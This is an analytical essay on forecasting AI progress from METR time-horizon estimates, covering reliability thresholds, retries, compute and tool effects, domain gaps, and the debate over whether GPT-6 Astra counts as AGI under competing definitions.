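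Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans have a fairly small effect on forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, moving the horizons by that factor shifts a predicted date by about four months.

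### Requiring success four times out of five

An employer would rarely accept a worker who failed half the time. METR also reports horizons for 80 per cent success, which its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found were roughly a fifth as long as those for 50 per cent. For GPT-5, METR estimated 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025). For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, so the longer horizon was about 14 times the shorter. A correction in March reduced the longer horizon to about 12 hours and slightly raised the shorter one.

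The formula makes it possible to continue GPT-5's curve to higher standards:

| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The rows still show why a model may be impressive on a two-hour project but unsuitable for a job in which one mistake in a hundred is too many.

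If horizons double every 3.6 months, requiring 80 per cent reliability instead of 50 delays a given milestone by about eight months when the 50 per cent horizon is 5 times the 80 per cent horizon, and by about fourteen months when it is 14 times as long. The delay is proportional to the doubling time. So two forecasters who agree on the tasks, the model and the rate of progress can still differ by about a year if they require different levels of reliability.

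### More attempts, more reasoning and better tools

A success rate also depends on how much computation the agent may use. METR limits the time and the tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) for each run. It checks whether the limit was high enough, so its horizons are meant to reflect what a model can do with an ample budget, and they don't include a price.

A larger budget allows more attempts at each task, but extra attempts help less than you would expect from the 50 per cent figure. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50 per cent with one attempt at each task and 66 per cent with five, and further attempts can't raise it above 67 per cent. If every attempt at every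 task had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, five attempts would give 97 per cent. Someone also has to identify the successful attempt, which is easy when a computer marks the work but may be expensive when a person has to.

Models also use computation to reason before they answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a basic estimate of 7.2 hours for Astra's time horizon without a written chain of thought. The interval starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit, because Astra answered nearly everything correctly on ten of the benchmarks. Adding hypothetical harder benchmarks reduced the estimate, in some versions to less than half an hour. The tasks differ from METR's, so this figure is not directly comparable with a working week, but reasoning probably accounts for a large part of what Astra can do.

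The software around the model had a smaller effect in METR's tests. When METR moved five models to new software and kept the tasks the same, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, but all these changes were well within the margins of error. On the larger set of tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. The software mattered far more on ARC-AGI-3, where one setup discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the effect of tools and memory evidently depends heavily on the test.

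A developer can also report time alongside the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes a task. Astra scored higher in less time, so we can rank the two without deciding how many minutes a percentage point is worth.

### Tidy tests and real work

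The choice of tasks can shift a forecast more than the choice between a 50 and an 80 per cent success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap equals 19 to 24 months of progress. The models it compared are old, and computer use has improved greatly since, so the gap may now be different.

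METR's November update also included work that a computer can't mark. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers can train models effectively in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. Training a model to choose a promising research direction is harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

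OpenAI published figures from its own research staff in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, without human help. They succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to inference. These results suggest a 50 per cent horizon of a few hours, not a week.

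The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap discredits many forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares company data with horizons he estimated from METR's results and an index of other benchmarks. At 80 per cent success, his estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, his method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

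The larger ratio probably exaggerates the disagreement with METR. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours at 50 per cent success, the usual ratios imply roughly three to eight hours at 80 per cent, not 26.7. That is still 15 to 40 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the remaining gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed as stated. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no agent could exceed 80 per cent at any length. But employees also have to deal with confused or impossible requests, so the company data are more relevant to a forecast about employment. METR's tests are better for comparing models under the same conditions.

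### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for journalists, its president, Greg Brockman, said "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to look back on this time, and perhaps this model, as the moment AGI was created. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he particularly valued Astra's ability to operate a computer, often at "superhuman speed". A few days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

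OpenAI's leaders disagreed with each other. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), which asks why people still hesitate to call the model AGI, collected their statements from about the same time. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought it was 80 per cent of the way there. Brockman himself told a reporter that AGI was now more of a spiritual concept, no longer tied to the Microsoft contract. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

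On 10 September, AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over many years. The tests included Turing's game, the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and the Employment Test, in which machines have to do paid human jobs. They also included ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would accept eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Nobody had tried many of these tests on Astra, and for Turing's game AGI Society could cite only evidence about earlier GPT models.

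The results that did exist were uneven. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam. AGI Society also separated Astra's achievements from those of other systems. OpenAI had just announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

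Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and expected to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that it couldn't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition was stable enough to judge the claim by. She asked which humans Astra was supposed to be smarter than, and with "what tools, memory, or other forms of scaffolding". Majumdar's notation was designed to answer similar questions.

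Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google also objected, telling Musser that AGI had arrived years earlier, when language models became able to attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He judges by the breadth of tasks a model can attempt and sets no minimum level of performance. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

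### The claim under each definition

**Performance with no limit on resources.** This is the easiest standard for Astra to meet, since OpenAI may use unlimited resources. If AGI means matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, as Genewein and colleagues define it, the claim that Astra is AGI is plausible. The trivial failures Walsh cites would refute a claim about all human abilities, but not one about most of them. The useless AI-designed evaluations are also weak evidence against the claim, because the median person couldn't design one that METR's staff would use. Still, nobody has tested Astra against ordinary people across a representative range of tasks. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is much stricter, and Astra's published results don't show that it would get full marks for every ability.

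**Wang's condition of insufficient knowledge and resources.** Wang wants a system that keeps learning from everything it does. Astra adapts when it works out an unfamiliar game, and it invented a shorthand for keeping track of one, but Huxiu points out that the model discards such notation afterwards and can't build on it in later tasks. An agent with a good file of notes might come closer, though evaluators would have to test it over months of varied work rather than in separate games that each begin afresh. On present evidence, Astra meets Wang's condition within a task but not across tasks.

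Brockman and Huang named no tasks, success rate or resource limit, so on Majumdar's view the claim is incomplete. Other people can complete it in ways that give opposite answers. For example, it is true that Astra completes 70 per cent of OSWorld 2.0 tasks in about 40 minutes each, but the same claim with a required rate of 90 per cent is false. Neither version is about general intelligence, because OSWorld covers only computer use, but the answer for a fuller list of tasks would also depend on the pass mark.

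**Efficiency of learning.** Astra needed fewer moves than people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, and later models have improved on its score in the standard setup. By that measure, the claim has strong support within small games. The claim fails a stricter test from Bach, who told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from less reading. Chollet's formula can't be used to judge the claim without an estimate of the model's prior knowledge.

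Price is no longer the main obstacle to using AI for software jobs. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as an AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. Latent.Space had used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks before writing this. It had early access to the model, as did most of the people behind the favourable examples, according to Huxiu. A low hourly price can also produce a large bill. Udinmwen reports that coding agents cost some researchers up to $23,000 a day, which would pay for more than 3,800 hours at $6 an hour.

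The cost of a failed attempt depends mostly on who has to check it. Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours at $60 an hour, or $180. An agent's attempt costs $6 and succeeds 46 per cent of the time, and the agent can retry after every failure with the same chance of success. If the engineer needs half an hour to check each attempt, an attempt costs $36 in total and a usable result costs about $78. If checking takes an hour and a half, a usable result costs about $209, so the engineer is cheaper even though the agent is just as capable.

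A low-cost system must also be autonomous and do better work than people to meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter. A system that completes fewer than half of its developer's own research tasks, each a few hours long, doesn't meet that standard in research, and much other work is less tidy than research code. Astra's one-week horizon doesn't make it a one-week AGI in Ngo's sense either. METR's figure means that Astra has an even chance of completing a software task that takes an expert a week, while Ngo requires a system to do most cognitive tasks better than most experts would in a week.
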